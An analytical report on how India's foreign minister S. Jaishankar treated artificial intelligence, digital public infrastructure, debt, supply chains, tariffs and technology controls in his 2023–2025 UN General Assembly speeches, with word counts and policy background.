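# Technology and AI in S. Jaishankar's UN General Assembly Speeches, 2023–2025

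## The three speeches and how much they say about technology

Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, India's external affairs minister (foreign minister), gave India's national statement to the United Nations General Assembly in September 2023, September 2024 and September 2025. He is a career diplomat who served as ambassador to China and the United States, and then as foreign secretary, the foreign ministry's top official, before becoming minister in 2019. Each speech was 1,600 or 1,700 words long and covered most of India's foreign policy. He mentioned artificial intelligence in one clause in 2023, not at all in 2024, and in a three-sentence paragraph in 2025. He said more about technology in general, praising digital public services in all three speeches, raising supply chains in 2024, and complaining in 2025 of tighter control over technology. He treated technology as a tool of development, warned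 against dependence on a few suppliers, and asked for a UN in which developing countries have more say.

### The General Debate as a source

In the General Debate, held every year, each UN member state sets out its priorities to the General Assembly. Speakers read out statements one after another with little debate, though a state that objects to what it has heard can use a separate right of reply. Brazil has spoken first by tradition since 1947, and the United States speaks on the first day. Presidents and prime ministers mostly come next, then deputy leaders and foreign ministers, then ambassadors. In 2025, speakers came from 189 of the 193 member states and included 83 heads of state and 41 heads of government, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Concludes General Debate with Calls for Accountability, Inclusion*. It is quite normal for a foreign minister to give a country's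 speech. In 2024, Prime Minister Narendra Modi was in New York for the UN's Summit of the Future but left the General Debate to Jaishankar, as Vivek Katju noted in *Talking in major global spaces* (2024).

Political scientists have usually inferred governments' preferences from their votes in the General Assembly. Votes cover only the questions that come up, and states often vote with an eye to their bloc or an aid donor. Baturo, Dasandi and Mikhaylov (2017), in *Understanding State Preferences With Text As Data*, proposed the General Debate as a further source and assembled 7,314 statements from 1970 to 2014. They argue that governments are under less outside pressure in these speeches because no UN decision depends on them. Each government also picks its own subjects, so the space it gives an issue is some indication of how much the issue matters to it. A spokesperson for Germany's UN mission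 told them that a General Debate speech is "the most sovereign thing that a country does" as a member.

Freedom from pressure doesn't make the speeches candid. Baturo and colleagues quote a remark from 1959 that states appear in the debate "exclusively in the guise in which they wish to be known". One of their examples is President Obama, who used his 2012 speech to threaten Iran over its nuclear programme and his 2013 speech to offer diplomacy. It later came out that the two governments had been holding secret talks. A careful listener in 2013 could have worked out that American policy had changed, but would not have learned about the talks. *Words to unite nations* (Jankin, Baturo and Dasandi, 2025) describes the speeches as a way for governments both to reveal their positions and to try to win other states over to them.

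Another limit of the speeches is that Jaishankar gave them as a minister, mostly in the first person plural, so a listener can't separate his own convictions from his government's position. "Jaishankar's position" in these speeches therefore means the position the Indian government put on record through him.

### What each speech was about

The previous year's speech, *India's Statement delivered by the External Affairs Minister, Dr. S. Jaishankar* (2022), provides a baseline. In about 1,730 words, he did not mention artificial intelligence, and he used the word "technology" twice and "debt" three times. He already said that technology had multiplied capabilities and added to vulnerabilities, and he called for "reformed multilateralism", India's phrase for changing international bodies, above all the Security Council, so that they represent today's membership.

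When Jaishankar spoke on 26 September 2023, India still held the yearly presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, and had hosted its summit in New Delhi earlier that month. *Priorities for the 78th Session of the United Nations General Assembly* (2023), from India's Ministry of External Affairs, gives the session's theme as rebuilding trust and solidarity, with faster progress on the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the UN's development targets for 2030. Jaishankar devoted much of his *National Statement by External Affairs Minister, Dr. S. Jaishankar* (2023) to the G20, which he presented as proof that a different kind of diplomacy could work. India had begun its presidency by consulting 125 nations of the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific for which India says it speaks. The G20 had then admitted the African Union as a permanent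 member at India's initiative, and he held this up as an example for the Security Council. Among the summit's other results, he listed recognition for digital public infrastructure (DPI), the shared digital systems for identity, payments and data on which governments and firms build services. The clause on AI is in the same list. He was sharper in the rest of the speech, saying that a few nations still set the agenda and define the norms. He also said the world should not put up with unequal access to vaccines, evasion of responsibility for climate change, or the steering of food and energy towards the wealthy.

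A year later the tone was darker. In his *Statement by External Affairs Minister, Dr. S. Jaishankar* (2024), delivered on 28 September, Jaishankar used that year's theme, "Leaving no one behind", to ask who falls behind and why. He spoke of the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, unfair trade, projects that load countries with debt, and production concentrated in too few places. He said technology, long a source of hope, had become "equally a factor of anxiety". In response to these problems, he described five things India was doing, from small loans for street vendors to disaster relief abroad, and offered its digital public infrastructure as a template for others. He called the UN "anachronistic" and asked for a more representative one. He also devoted about 175 words, a tenth of the speech, to Pakistan. The Hindu's *Jaishankar hits back at Pakistan in U.N. General Assembly address* (2024) put that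 passage in the headline, while UN Geneva's *Indian minister says 'we can change the world for the better'* (2024) opened with his complaints about war, trade, climate change and the loss of trust between states.

The 2025 session marked the UN's 80th anniversary. Its theme, according to Free Press Journal's *External Affairs Minister Jaishankar Leads India's Voice At UNGA80* (2025), was "Better Together: 80 Years and More for Peace, Development and Human Rights". In his *Statement by External Affairs Minister, Dr. S. Jaishankar* (2025), delivered on 27 September, Jaishankar asked how the UN had lived up to expectations and went through the wars, the slow progress on the SDGs, climate promises, vaccines, food and energy, and trade. His economic complaints included tighter control over technology and the grip on supply chains and critical minerals. He then turned to terrorism, particularly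 the killing of tourists at Pahalgam that April, before arguing that the UN had lost its credibility because of resistance to reform. The later part of the speech covered India, including more than 600 development projects in 78 countries, earthquake relief for Afghanistan and Myanmar, peacekeepers, digital services, the paragraph on AI, and the principles of self-reliance, security and self-confidence. UN News's *'The UN is in a state of crisis'* covered the AI paragraph in part of one sentence, which also mentioned start-ups and infrastructure.

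### Counting the words

All these texts are the Indian government's own versions, not the verbatim records that the UN makes of each sitting. A verbatim record of the 2023 speech exists in the United Nations' *General Assembly official records, 78th session* (2023), but the counts use the text that India lodged with the UN, which reproduces the foreign ministry's web page. The 2024 speech has two versions. The one on the United Nations' site, *India Statement*, is a prepared text marked "Check against delivery", which warns that the speaker may depart from it. India's UN mission posted the other, which is probably closer to what Jaishankar said, since it has "Madam President" where the prepared text has "Mr. President". Otherwise the two differ by a few words, and every term in the table occurs equally often in both. The 2025 text also comes from the mission.

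The counts are of exact terms, so "digitally", "digitization" and "terrorists" are not in them.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length in words (approximate) | 1,720 | 1,700 | 1,620 |
| Artificial intelligence | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Technology | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Digital | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Debt | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Supply chains | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Global South | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Terrorism | 1 | 5 | 10 |
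| Security Council | 2 | 0 | 2 (as "the Council") |

Most of these rows tell us little about India's priorities. The speeches are of ordinary length for the General Debate (Baturo and colleagues put the average statement at about 1,450 words in 2014, down from over 8,000 in 1970), which is short enough that a single sentence can make the difference between a zero and a one. A change of one is therefore not good evidence that concern about supply chains rose or that concern about debt fell. Similarly, the drop to zero mentions of AI in 2024 and the return in 2025 could reflect either a change in Indian policy or a speechwriter running out of room.

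The word counts also don't distinguish passing mentions from those that matter to the argument. Two of the three mentions of "technology" in 2023 are nearly incidental. Jaishankar listed it among the needs of Pacific island states, and near the end he paired it with tradition as one of the things India offers. One of the two mentions in 2025 is a complaint about other states' restrictions, which is much more important to his argument. The counts can also understate how much he discussed a topic. In 2024 he spent about 110 words on how welfare payments, small loans and farmers' support reach people without middlemen, but he used the word "digital" only once in that passage.

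The length of a passage is a better guide. The AI paragraph of 2025 has 41 words, about 2.5% of the speech. In the same speech, the two paragraphs on terrorism have about 190 words, and the paragraph on UN reform has just under 80, including the demand for more permanent and non-permanent seats on the Security Council. In 2023, the sentence that mentions AI has 12 words. If the space a government gives to a subject is a sign of its importance, as Baturo and colleagues argue, AI was a minor subject for India in the General Debate in all three years. The differences are large enough that adding or removing a sentence would not change that.

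A topic's absence from a speech is harder to interpret than a brief mention. Jaishankar used the word "terrorism" only once in 2023, down from six times the year before, but India clearly had not stopped caring about it. He used the word more in the next two speeches because in 2024 he was answering remarks Pakistan had made at the Assembly a day earlier, and in 2025 he was speaking five months after the Pahalgam attack. Similarly, he never named the Security Council in 2024, even though he called the reform of multilateralism an imperative.

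So the absence of AI from the 2024 speech means little by itself, and the subject was on Jaishankar's agenda that week. On 26 September, two days before the speech, he met the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres. They discussed the Summit of the Future, climate change, artificial intelligence and geopolitical developments, according to the United Nations' *Readout of the Secretary-General's meeting with H.E. Mr. Subrahmanyam Jaishankar* (2024), which does not record what either man said about them. The day before, another senior Indian official had told a Security Council debate that the multilateral response was falling seriously short on several threats. The text of that statement, published by the Permanent Mission of India to the UN as *Leadership for Peace* (2024), lists "new & emerging technologies" second, after terrorism.

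## AI and digital public services as tools for development

In his 2023 list of G20 results, Jaishankar said that some addressed old problems, such as the gender divide, and others "new concerns such as responsible harnessing of Artificial Intelligence". His wording follows a heading in the summit's New Delhi Leaders' Declaration, "Harnessing Artificial Intelligence (AI) Responsibly for Good and for All", so the paragraph under it is the best guide to what he meant.

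According to the text kept by the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto, the leaders reaffirmed the G20's 2019 AI principles there and agreed to try to share information on using AI in the digital economy. They promised to follow a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation that would maximise AI's benefits and take its risks into account, and to promote responsible AI for reaching the SDGs. They said that human rights, explainability, bias, privacy and human oversight, among other matters, "must be addressed", but did not say by whom or by when. They also promised further discussions on international governance of AI, and a government could have kept all these promises without changing its laws.

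The leaders were more specific about DPI. They welcomed a voluntary framework for building it and India's plan for an online repository where countries could share their systems. They only took note of India's proposal for a One Future Alliance, which would give poorer countries training, technical help and funding for DPI. In diplomatic drafting, taking note stops short of support. Jaishankar had more to say about digital services than about AI. He said digital delivery had let Indian programmes grow, made them more efficient and fought corruption. He also said the "democratization of technology", by which he meant spreading access to it widely, had inspired innovation.

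In 2024, Jaishankar called technology a "factor of anxiety" without saying which technology he meant or who was anxious. AI is a plausible reading, given his talk with Guterres that week, but so are disinformation and foreign-built telecoms networks. Later in the speech, he presented India's digital public infrastructure and its "people's pharmacy" of affordable medicines as part of a vision in which technology is used "to empower, not to dominate", though he did not name anyone who uses it to dominate. His examples of empowerment were all Indian, such as farmers who receive support three times a year "at the click of a button" and street vendors who take digital payments.

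By 2025, AI had its own paragraph in Jaishankar's speech. He called it a "horizontal and cross-cutting technology" with "a particular promise for development", said India would harness it "responsibly for human welfare", and promised that "inclusion and impact" would guide the summit India was to host in 2026. A horizontal technology is one that many sectors can use, like electricity. *ORF and India's UN Mission Host High-Level Event* (Jayaraman, 2025) reports that S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's electronics and IT ministry, also applied the term to AI that week, at a New York event on 24 September where Jaishankar spoke too. If AI is horizontal, a government can add it to existing farming, health and school programmes, much as India did with digital identity and payments. The AI paragraph comes directly after one in which Jaishankar praised digital public infrastructure (DPI)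 and offered to share India's "experiences and tools".

### How the systems pay a benefit

The farmers' payment that Jaishankar mentioned in 2024 is PM-KISAN, which the government launched in February 2019. It gives landholding farm families 6,000 rupees a year (about $66 at the exchange rate of early 2026) in three instalments. Prokerala's *PM-KISAN direct payments to farmers cross Rs 4.64 lakh crore mark* (2026), based on a government factsheet, sets out the steps:

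1. The farmer registers on the scheme's website or app, or at a local service centre. The state government checks that the family is eligible and uploads its details.
2. The system checks the farmer's bank details and Aadhaar number, the identity number that India issues against a person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. It screens out people who do not qualify.
3. The state gives final approval, and the central government's financial management system verifies the bank account and generates a payment order.
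4. The agriculture department sanctions the payment. Banks and the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs the country's shared payment networks, credit the money to the farmer's account.

To be paid, a farmer also needs a land record on the portal, a bank account linked to Aadhaar and a completed electronic identity check (e-KYC). The data system shows that the family has land, the identity system confirms the claimant's identity, and the payment system identifies where to send the money. The scheme can therefore pay tens of millions of people in one day. On 30 October 2026, Prime Minister Modi released the 24th instalment, worth more than 186 billion rupees, to over 93 million families, according to Punjabi Jagran's *PM ਕਿਸਾਨ ਯੋਜਨਾ* (2026). The scheme has paid out more than 4.64 trillion rupees since 2019.

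Jaishankar's phrase "without using intermediaries" is accurate for the payments, since no local official handles cash. It is less accurate for applications, because state officials still decide who is eligible and some farmers need a service centre's help to register.

The street vendors in his speech rely on another part of the system, the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which lets people send money between bank accounts by phone. NPCI (2026) counted 21.7 billion UPI transactions in January 2026, worth about $312 billion.

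India offers these systems abroad through a website, India Stack Global, and through agreements between governments. By February 2026 it had signed such agreements with 24 countries, according to IANS's *India Stack Global to facilitate DPI adoption by partner nations*. Indian Masterminds' *India signs MoUs with 23 countries* (2026) names 23 of them, including Brazil, Colombia, Ethiopia, Kenya, Tanzania, Sri Lanka, Mongolia, Papua New Guinea and several Caribbean states. An agreement to cooperate is weak evidence that a country has built anything. The evidence is better for payments, because the government told parliament that UPI was working in the United Arab Emirates, Singapore, Bhutan, Nepal, Sri Lanka, France, Mauritius and Qatar, according to IANS's *UPI now live in over 8 countries* (2026). Of those eight, only Sri Lanka is also among the 23. A country where UPI payments work has not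 necessarily adopted India's way of paying benefits, which also needs the identity and data systems.

### Whom the systems leave out

The checks that stop false claims can also block a farmer with a genuine claim whose name is misspelt in the land register, whose bank account is not linked to Aadhaar, or whose fingerprints are too worn to scan. New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, reported in February 2026 that 4.285 million farmers had not completed e-KYC. Farmers who have not done so may miss their next instalment, according to Outlook Money's *PM Kisan 23rd instalment date announced*. The 4.285 million figure doesn't show how many tried and failed, never tried, or were not entitled to the money.

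Another official figure has the same problem. PM-KISAN had paid over 110 million families at one time or another by November 2025, according to *21st Instalment of PM-KISAN* (2025), a factsheet from the government's Press Information Bureau. That is at least 16 million more families than received the October 2026 instalment. Some of the families no longer paid will have died out or been ineligible from the start, and others may have failed a check.

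The government replies that it has made the checks easier and searched for the people they missed. Farmers can complete e-KYC with a one-time password, a biometric scan or a face scan, and they can do the face scan at home on a phone. Organiser's *PM Modi Transfers Rs 18,000 crore under 21st PM-KISAN instalment* (2025), from a magazine sympathetic to the government, credits a 2023 outreach campaign with finding and enrolling over ten million farmers. These efforts do address the criticism, but the enrolments also mean that the scheme had missed those farmers for up to four years.

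Officials also defend the checks as protection against fraud and call them "tamper-proof". By December 2025 the government had recovered about 4.2 billion rupees from ineligible recipients, according to another factsheet from PIB. That is about 0.1 percent of what the scheme had paid out, so some ineligible people did get through at some stage. No improvement in the technology would help a tenant who farms someone else's land, because the scheme's rules require a family to hold land.

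Privacy is the other main objection. The links that direct a payment to the right account also connect a person's identity, land and bank details, so an official or hacker with access to them could learn a great deal about that person. The G20 leaders had written that digital public infrastructure should respect personal data and privacy, but Jaishankar did not mention privacy in any of the three speeches. "Tamper-proof" verification addresses concerns about fraud but not about how much the state knows.

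### From payments to AI

Indian officials present AI as the next stage after digital public infrastructure (DPI). In December 2025 a junior minister told a meeting at UN headquarters that India had learned from DPI that technology is most valuable when it is "inclusive by design, open by default, and trusted by citizens" (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, *Hon'ble Minister of State's Speech on "From Action to Impact"*, 2025). He said the same lesson would help with unequal access to computing power, data, talent and capital.

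Some of DPI's strengths carry over to AI, above all its reach. A government that can already identify farmers and knows which scheme they belong to can offer them an AI service cheaply. PM-KISAN has a chatbot, Kisan-eMitra, that answers questions about eligibility, documents and payments in 11 Indian languages. It had handled 9.5 million queries from 5.3 million farmers, according to TelecomTalk's *PM-KISAN Scheme Disburses Rs 4.27 Lakh Crore* (2026). These figures measure use and are little evidence of whether the answers were right. Farmers know when a payment hasn't arrived, but they may not be able to tell a wrong answer about eligibility from a correct one, which makes it harder for an AI service to be "trusted by citizens".

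The comparison does not hold for building advanced AI. India can give another country its identity or payment software at almost no cost, and the recipient can run it on ordinary computers. Training a leading AI model takes scarce chips and large amounts of capital and data, and a government's support for openness does not make these plentiful. The United States and China together hold roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure (Nolan, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). Mukesh Ambani, whose company Reliance has pledged $110 billion over seven years for AI and data infrastructure, called the cost of computing the main obstacle to adopting AI. The pledge comes to nearly $16 billion a year, more than twice the PM-KISAN budget for 2026–27. India is also seeking partners, and in November 2026 it joined a US-backed pact on the minerals, chip design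 and energy that AI needs (Hindustan Times, *San Francisco Declaration*, 2026).

Models that anyone can download narrow this gap for countries that want to use AI, but those countries still need computers to run them and still depend on whoever trains the next model. The argument from DPI to AI is therefore sound for delivering services but weak on who will own the technology. Jaishankar's 2025 paragraph covers only service delivery. He complained about technology control elsewhere in the speech but did not connect it to AI.

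### What "responsibly" meant

Jaishankar used "responsible" in 2023 and "responsibly" in 2025 without defining either. He came closest to a definition on 7 October 2025, ten days after that year's speech, at the Trust and Safety India Festival in New Delhi, a preparatory event for the AI summit. He said that responsible AI requires trust and safety, which for a society like India's means "indigenous tools and frameworks, self-assessment protocols for innovators and establishing relevant guidelines". He also wanted "adequate guardrails" to protect citizens online and a "balanced approach" to governing AI (Embassy of India, Kathmandu, *EAM's remarks at Trust & Safety India Festival 2025*, 2025).

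This is fairly light regulation. Developers would assess themselves against official guidelines, partly with tools built in India. He did not mention licences, compulsory outside testing or penalties. The approach is close to the "pro-innovation" one in the G20 declaration.

Jaishankar took the risks of AI more seriously than the UN speeches might suggest. He said worries about bias, ethics, privacy and vulnerability were "well-founded" because they came from experience. He warned that AI would create "new power centres" and that people could lose trust in the institutions they rely on every day. He said some of those shaping the debate about AI's benefits and risks had "skin in the game". He recast the earlier contrast between empowerment and domination as a choice between "democratization and domination" that depends on how people deploy a technology. He said he could see India's work on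 DPI "being extrapolated into the world of AI". He did not mention AI-enabled weapons or the possibility of people losing control of advanced systems.

The remarks are good evidence of what the government meant by the word that autumn, but weaker evidence of what it meant in 2023, when India was speaking for a G20 text that other governments had helped write.

### The summit of February 2026

India promised "inclusion and impact" for the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain and the first in the Global South. The summit's main result was a declaration with seven themes, among them skills, science, energy efficiency and "democratizing AI resources". By then democratisation meant access for countries as well as people. The participants wanted to enable "all countries to develop, adopt and deploy AI", according to Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact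 Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026).

Under that theme, the participants took note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a "voluntary and non-binding framework" for access to basic AI resources. Under other themes, they noted or recognised a platform for copying successful uses of AI from one country to another, a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI, and a network of scientific institutions. They did not commit to any amount of computing power or money, or to a date. Nolan criticises the participants for calling for equitable AI while sidestepping how few countries and companies can build the most advanced models.

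The list of signatories is the best evidence of inclusion. By 24 February, 91 countries and international organisations had endorsed the declaration, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). They included the United States, China, Russia and many small developing states. Signing required little of them. The United States endorsed the declaration even though the White House official Michael Kratsios said at the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI," as TIME reported.

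The companies' promises were narrower but easier to check. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Indian developer Sarvam AI were among the signatories of the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, according to DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026). They made two voluntary promises: to publish anonymised findings on how people use their systems, as evidence about jobs and skills, and to test the systems better in languages and cultures that developers have neglected. The second promise matters for inclusion because a chatbot that works badly in a farmer's language is of little use to that farmer. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan that any commitments at all were "a good sign". Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, objected that the official outcome omitted child safety, national security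 and loss of control, which people at the summit had discussed urgently.

Much of the money went to India. Its electronics minister expected over $200 billion of investment in AI and other advanced technology within two years, a good part of it probably from Indian conglomerates. Microsoft's plan to spend $50 billion across the Global South by 2030 was the main pledge that extended beyond India.

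Impact will take longer to judge. The junior minister who spoke at the UN in December had proposed a demanding test: "the number of lives we improve" rather than the number of declarations signed. The first relevant evidence should come from the companies, which agreed to publish their findings on use by the next AI summit, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*.

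## Debt, supply chains and control over technology

Jaishankar praised digital services for what they can do for a farmer or a street vendor. His economic complaints were about who supplies the money, goods and technology that other countries need, and what those suppliers can demand in return. He named no country in these passages, and his emphasis changed each year.

In 2023, Jaishankar cited debt as a success, saying the G20 summit in New Delhi had given due weight to "the resolution of debt vulnerabilities". He complained instead about food and energy, which he said the power of markets should not steer "from the needy to the wealthy". He was probably thinking of 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up prices and European buyers outbid poorer countries for gas. In his 2025 speech, he said the problem had existed "especially since 2022" and that "better-off societies" had claimed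 supplies first.

In his 2024 speech, Jaishankar said that "unviable projects raise debt levels" and that unfair trade practices threaten jobs. Later in the speech, he blamed the "over-concentration of production" for hollowing out many economies and damaging their social stability.

The 2025 speech no longer mentioned debt. Jaishankar said that "non-market practices", meaning subsidies and other state support that let producers undersell rivals and capture markets, had "gamed rules and regimes". He said the resulting concentration had "exposed the world to leveraging". He also cited tariff volatility, "heightened technology control", the grip on supply chains and critical minerals, and restrictions on "a global workplace".

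India still seemed concerned about debt. Four days before the speech, Jaishankar (2025), in *Remarks by EAM Dr. S. Jaishankar at High Level Meeting*, had listed uncertain investment flows and interest rates among the Global South's problems, and both affect what a poor country pays to borrow. The speech probably covered tariffs instead of debt because the United States had doubled its tariff on Indian goods a month earlier.

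### The mechanism behind the complaints

Jaishankar never set out a theory that joins all this together. The following is a reconstruction, mostly from three consecutive sentences on trade in the 2025 speech:

1. A few countries come to dominate the supply of something, often with help from their governments.
2. Producers elsewhere close or never start, so buyers come to depend on those few countries.
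3. The suppliers can then threaten to withhold the product, or attach conditions to it. This is the "leveraging".
4. The buyer's government changes its policies to avoid the harm, and so loses some of what Jaishankar called "freedom of choice".

Debt fits this mechanism if the lender is treated as the supplier and the borrower cannot get money elsewhere. Tariffs reverse the mechanism, because the exporter depends on a large customer. Jaishankar made this connection himself at a panel in New York that week, where he said countries now worry about over-dependence on markets as much as on supplies or connectivity, according to Madhyamam's *World needs global workforce, says S Jaishankar amid H-1B visa controversy*. The food and energy complaint fits worst, because rich buyers in 2022 could pay more and did not have to threaten anybody.

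His later remarks support the reconstruction. At a G20 meeting in Atlanta on 31 October 2026, he said that spreading production across more places could "discourage the weaponisation of finance, resources, production and market share", as quoted in IANS's *EAM Jaishankar calls for ‘right to industrialise’, resisting predatory practices* (2026). That list covers lenders, mining countries, manufacturers and large markets. However, he said this more than a year after the last of the three speeches, so it may partly reflect later developments in his thinking.

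Jaishankar does not link debt to AI or apply this mechanism to AI in any of the speeches. Applying it to AI is an inference from what he said about technology in general.

### Chinese loans and connectivity

Indian journalists took the 2024 lines on debt to be about China. ThePrint's *Any connectivity that clouds territorial integrity acquires strategic connotations* (2024), a report from the news agency PTI, calls them a "veiled reference to China". Metro Vaartha's article of the same title uses the same wording and specifies the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of loans and construction for ports, railways and power stations abroad. The two reports are so alike that they should count as one reading.

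It is very likely the right one. In his next sentence Jaishankar objected to connectivity that "flouts sovereignty and territorial integrity" (press reports have "clouds" instead of "flouts"). One Belt and Road route, the China–Pakistan Economic Corridor, runs through a part of Kashmir that Pakistan holds and India claims, and India has refused to join the initiative largely for that reason. The 2023 speech has a fainter hint. Jaishankar said India had been the first to step forward when Sri Lanka's economy collapsed, and Razdan, in *India, not China, best suited to lead developing world*, contrasted this with the charge by India and many Western countries that Chinese "debt diplomacy" had caused the collapse. Jaishankar was still asking for diversification "including in connectivity" in October 2026.

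Whether Chinese lending traps borrowers is disputed. Those who think it does point to Hambantota, a port that Sri Lanka built with Chinese loans and leased to a Chinese company for 99 years in 2017. Loan contracts also give them some support. *How China Lends* (Gelpern et al., 2021) examined 100 of these and found broad secrecy clauses, promises to keep the debt out of joint restructurings with other creditors, and terms that could let the lender demand early repayment over a policy dispute. However, China held only about a fifth of Sri Lanka's public foreign debt when the country defaulted in 2022, less than bondholders held. The $1.1 billion from the Hambantota lease went into Sri Lanka's reserves and did not cancel the port loans. *Debt Relief with Chinese Characteristics* (Acker, Brautigam and Huang, 2020) found no asset seizures in two decades of Chinese debt relief in Africa. The evidence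 therefore supports the claim that Chinese lenders' contracts give them considerable leverage, but not that they lend in order to take over ports. Jaishankar's phrase "unviable projects" commits him only to the much more defensible view that some of the projects were bad investments.

### Factories and minerals

The complaints about concentrated production also point to China. In another speech, Jaishankar spoke of a third of the world's manufacturing moving to "a single geography", according to Outlook Business' *Trade Calculations Being Overturned by Tariff Volatility*. No country other than China makes close to that much.

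The "grip" on critical minerals probably meant Chinese controls on rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in strong magnets and other products. China introduced controls on some of them in April 2025. It announced much broader ones that October, paused these for a year after a summit between Presidents Xi and Trump, and in November 2026 extended the pause to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The October measures came after Jaishankar's speech, so he can only have meant the April ones. Those remain in force, and exporters still need a licence for each shipment of seven elements, including the dysprosium and terbium used in magnets for electric cars and missiles, according to *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) in the newsletter Global Rift.

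A supplier that cuts off its customers can hurt them before they find a replacement, because mines and refineries take years to build. The April 2025 controls forced carmakers to cut production, and full use of the October ones would put $6.5 trillion of yearly output outside China at risk, the International Energy Agency estimated in an outlook summarised in ANI's *Critical Mineral Supply Risk to $6.5 Trillion Industry* (2026). This leverage may weaken over time, since the supplier loses sales and its customers have a reason to look elsewhere. The agency also thinks that stockpiling the riskiest materials would cost less than $900 million a year, so countries can gain some time fairly cheaply.

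India's case shows why having the ore isn't enough. India has large deposits of rare earths in the mineral monazite but imports essentially all its sintered magnets, the strong kind used in motors, according to Hindustan Times' *Not an embargo* (2026). Monazite also contains radioactive thorium, which makes it harder to exploit.

### Tariffs and visas

The trade passage of the 2025 speech was also aimed at the United States. The Hitavada's *Bharat will always maintain its freedom of choice* (2025) sets Jaishankar's remarks on tariff volatility against the 50% tariff that Washington was then charging on Indian goods, half of it a penalty for buying Russian oil. The Trump administration was using access to the American market as leverage to change where India bought its oil. Jaishankar also said countries must "resist political interference and economic pressures".

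The terms have changed several times since. President Trump suspended the oil penalty from 7 February 2026, cutting the rate to 25%, and promised a further cut to 18% (Thompson Hine, *President Trump Lowers IEEPA-Based Tariffs on India*, 2026). In July, after an investigation into forced labour, his administration set an additional 10% duty on India under a different law, exempting about 45% of India's exports (IANS, *India in Lower Tier US Section 301 Tariffs*, 2026). On 25 November it proposed a 25% tariff, or 17% if India agrees to a trade deal, with hearings to follow in January (The Hitavada, *US proposes 25% tariffs on India*, 2026). Experts cited in Dey's *U.S. tariff lever to push trade talks* (2026) warn that Washington is explicitly tying the lower rate to a deal.

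In the same proposal, the US trade office accused India of the kind of concentrated production that Jaishankar complains about. It said India's surpluses in medicines, steel and electronics reveal "dependencies on Indian manufacturing in certain key sectors". India is a much smaller manufacturer than China, and a trade surplus is poor evidence that customers have no alternative. Still, governments tend to describe concentrated production as dangerous when it is in another country.

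"Restricting the evolution of a global workplace" is the vaguest of the phrases. Eight days before the speech, Trump had put a $100,000 charge on new petitions for H-1B visas, the main US visa for skilled workers, most of whose recipients are Indian. The order was to last 12 months unless he extended it. Outlook India's *Jaishankar Outlines Global Workforce Challenges Amid H-1B Fees And Trade Shifts* connects Jaishankar's remarks at the New York panel with the charge. He argued more broadly there that rich countries do not have enough workers of their own and will need people from elsewhere, wherever those people work. The phrase would therefore also cover limits on outsourcing and remote work.

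### Technology control and India's access to chips

Technology control means a state's limits on the export or use of advanced technology. Digital Watch's *Digital on Day 5 of UNGA80*, a summary of that day's speeches, gives the phrase as "high-tech control" but doesn't specify whose controls are meant. It could refer to American licences for AI chips, the best-known example, or to controls by China, which banned exports of some rare-earth processing technology in 2023. By November 2026 China was copying the American controls that it condemns as "technological hegemony", according to an article in The Diplomat summarised in IANS's *China tightens export curbs on key products to gain geopolitical clout* (2026).

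AI chips are the clearest example of this mechanism. The American company Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. India has no factory that can make them, and the plant that the Tata group is building at Dholera in Gujarat is meant to make chips of 28 nanometres and above, which are several generations behind. An Indian company that wants to train a large model must therefore either buy chips whose sale the US government can block or rent them from someone who has them.

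Washington came close to using this power in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped chip exports to most countries, including India, while exempting 18 close allies and partners. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before the caps took effect. The rule that threatened India most directly was therefore already gone when Jaishankar complained of "heightened" control that September. He may have been thinking of how easily another rule could replace it.

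One did in November 2026, though not for India. The Commerce Department's new rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in data centres abroad. It requires new licences for advanced AI chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the department sees a high risk that buyers will divert them, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The department skipped the usual public consultation. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from the five-country requirement, as Prokerala's *US targets China's remote access to AI chips* (2026) notes, so an American cloud company in São Paulo could get chips more easily than a Brazilian one.

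India's position is better because it has been negotiating. In February 2026, the two governments said in the White House's *United States-India Joint Statement* (2026) that they would "significantly increase" trade in graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI, and other data-centre goods. India said it intended to buy $500 billion of American products over five years. The two also agreed to cooperate on export controls and act together against other countries' non-market policies, according to South Asian Herald (2026). The statement neither guarantees India chips nor makes them conditional on these commitments. The trade agreement that was supposed to follow was still unsigned in mid-November, according to Business Standard's *India-US deal may be inked after Washington settles its tariff framework* (2026).

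### The remedies

Jaishankar offered four economic remedies in one sentence of his 2024 speech. "Democratizing global production" means having more countries make things, which directly addresses concentration. Resilient supply chains give buyers another source when one fails or refuses to sell. He did not define "trusted digital services", but the term usually means services whose supplier will not spy on users or cut off access. In an "open-source culture", developers publish their code for others to inspect, change and run, so users can keep using the software if the original supplier withdraws.

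In 2025 Jaishankar presented de-risking, which means reducing dependence on a single supplier or market, as a "growing compulsion". He presented self-reliance as one of India's guiding principles and defined it as "developing our own capabilities, building our own strengths and nurturing our own talent". A country can de-risk while still buying everything from abroad, provided that it buys from several places, but self-reliance involves producing more at home.

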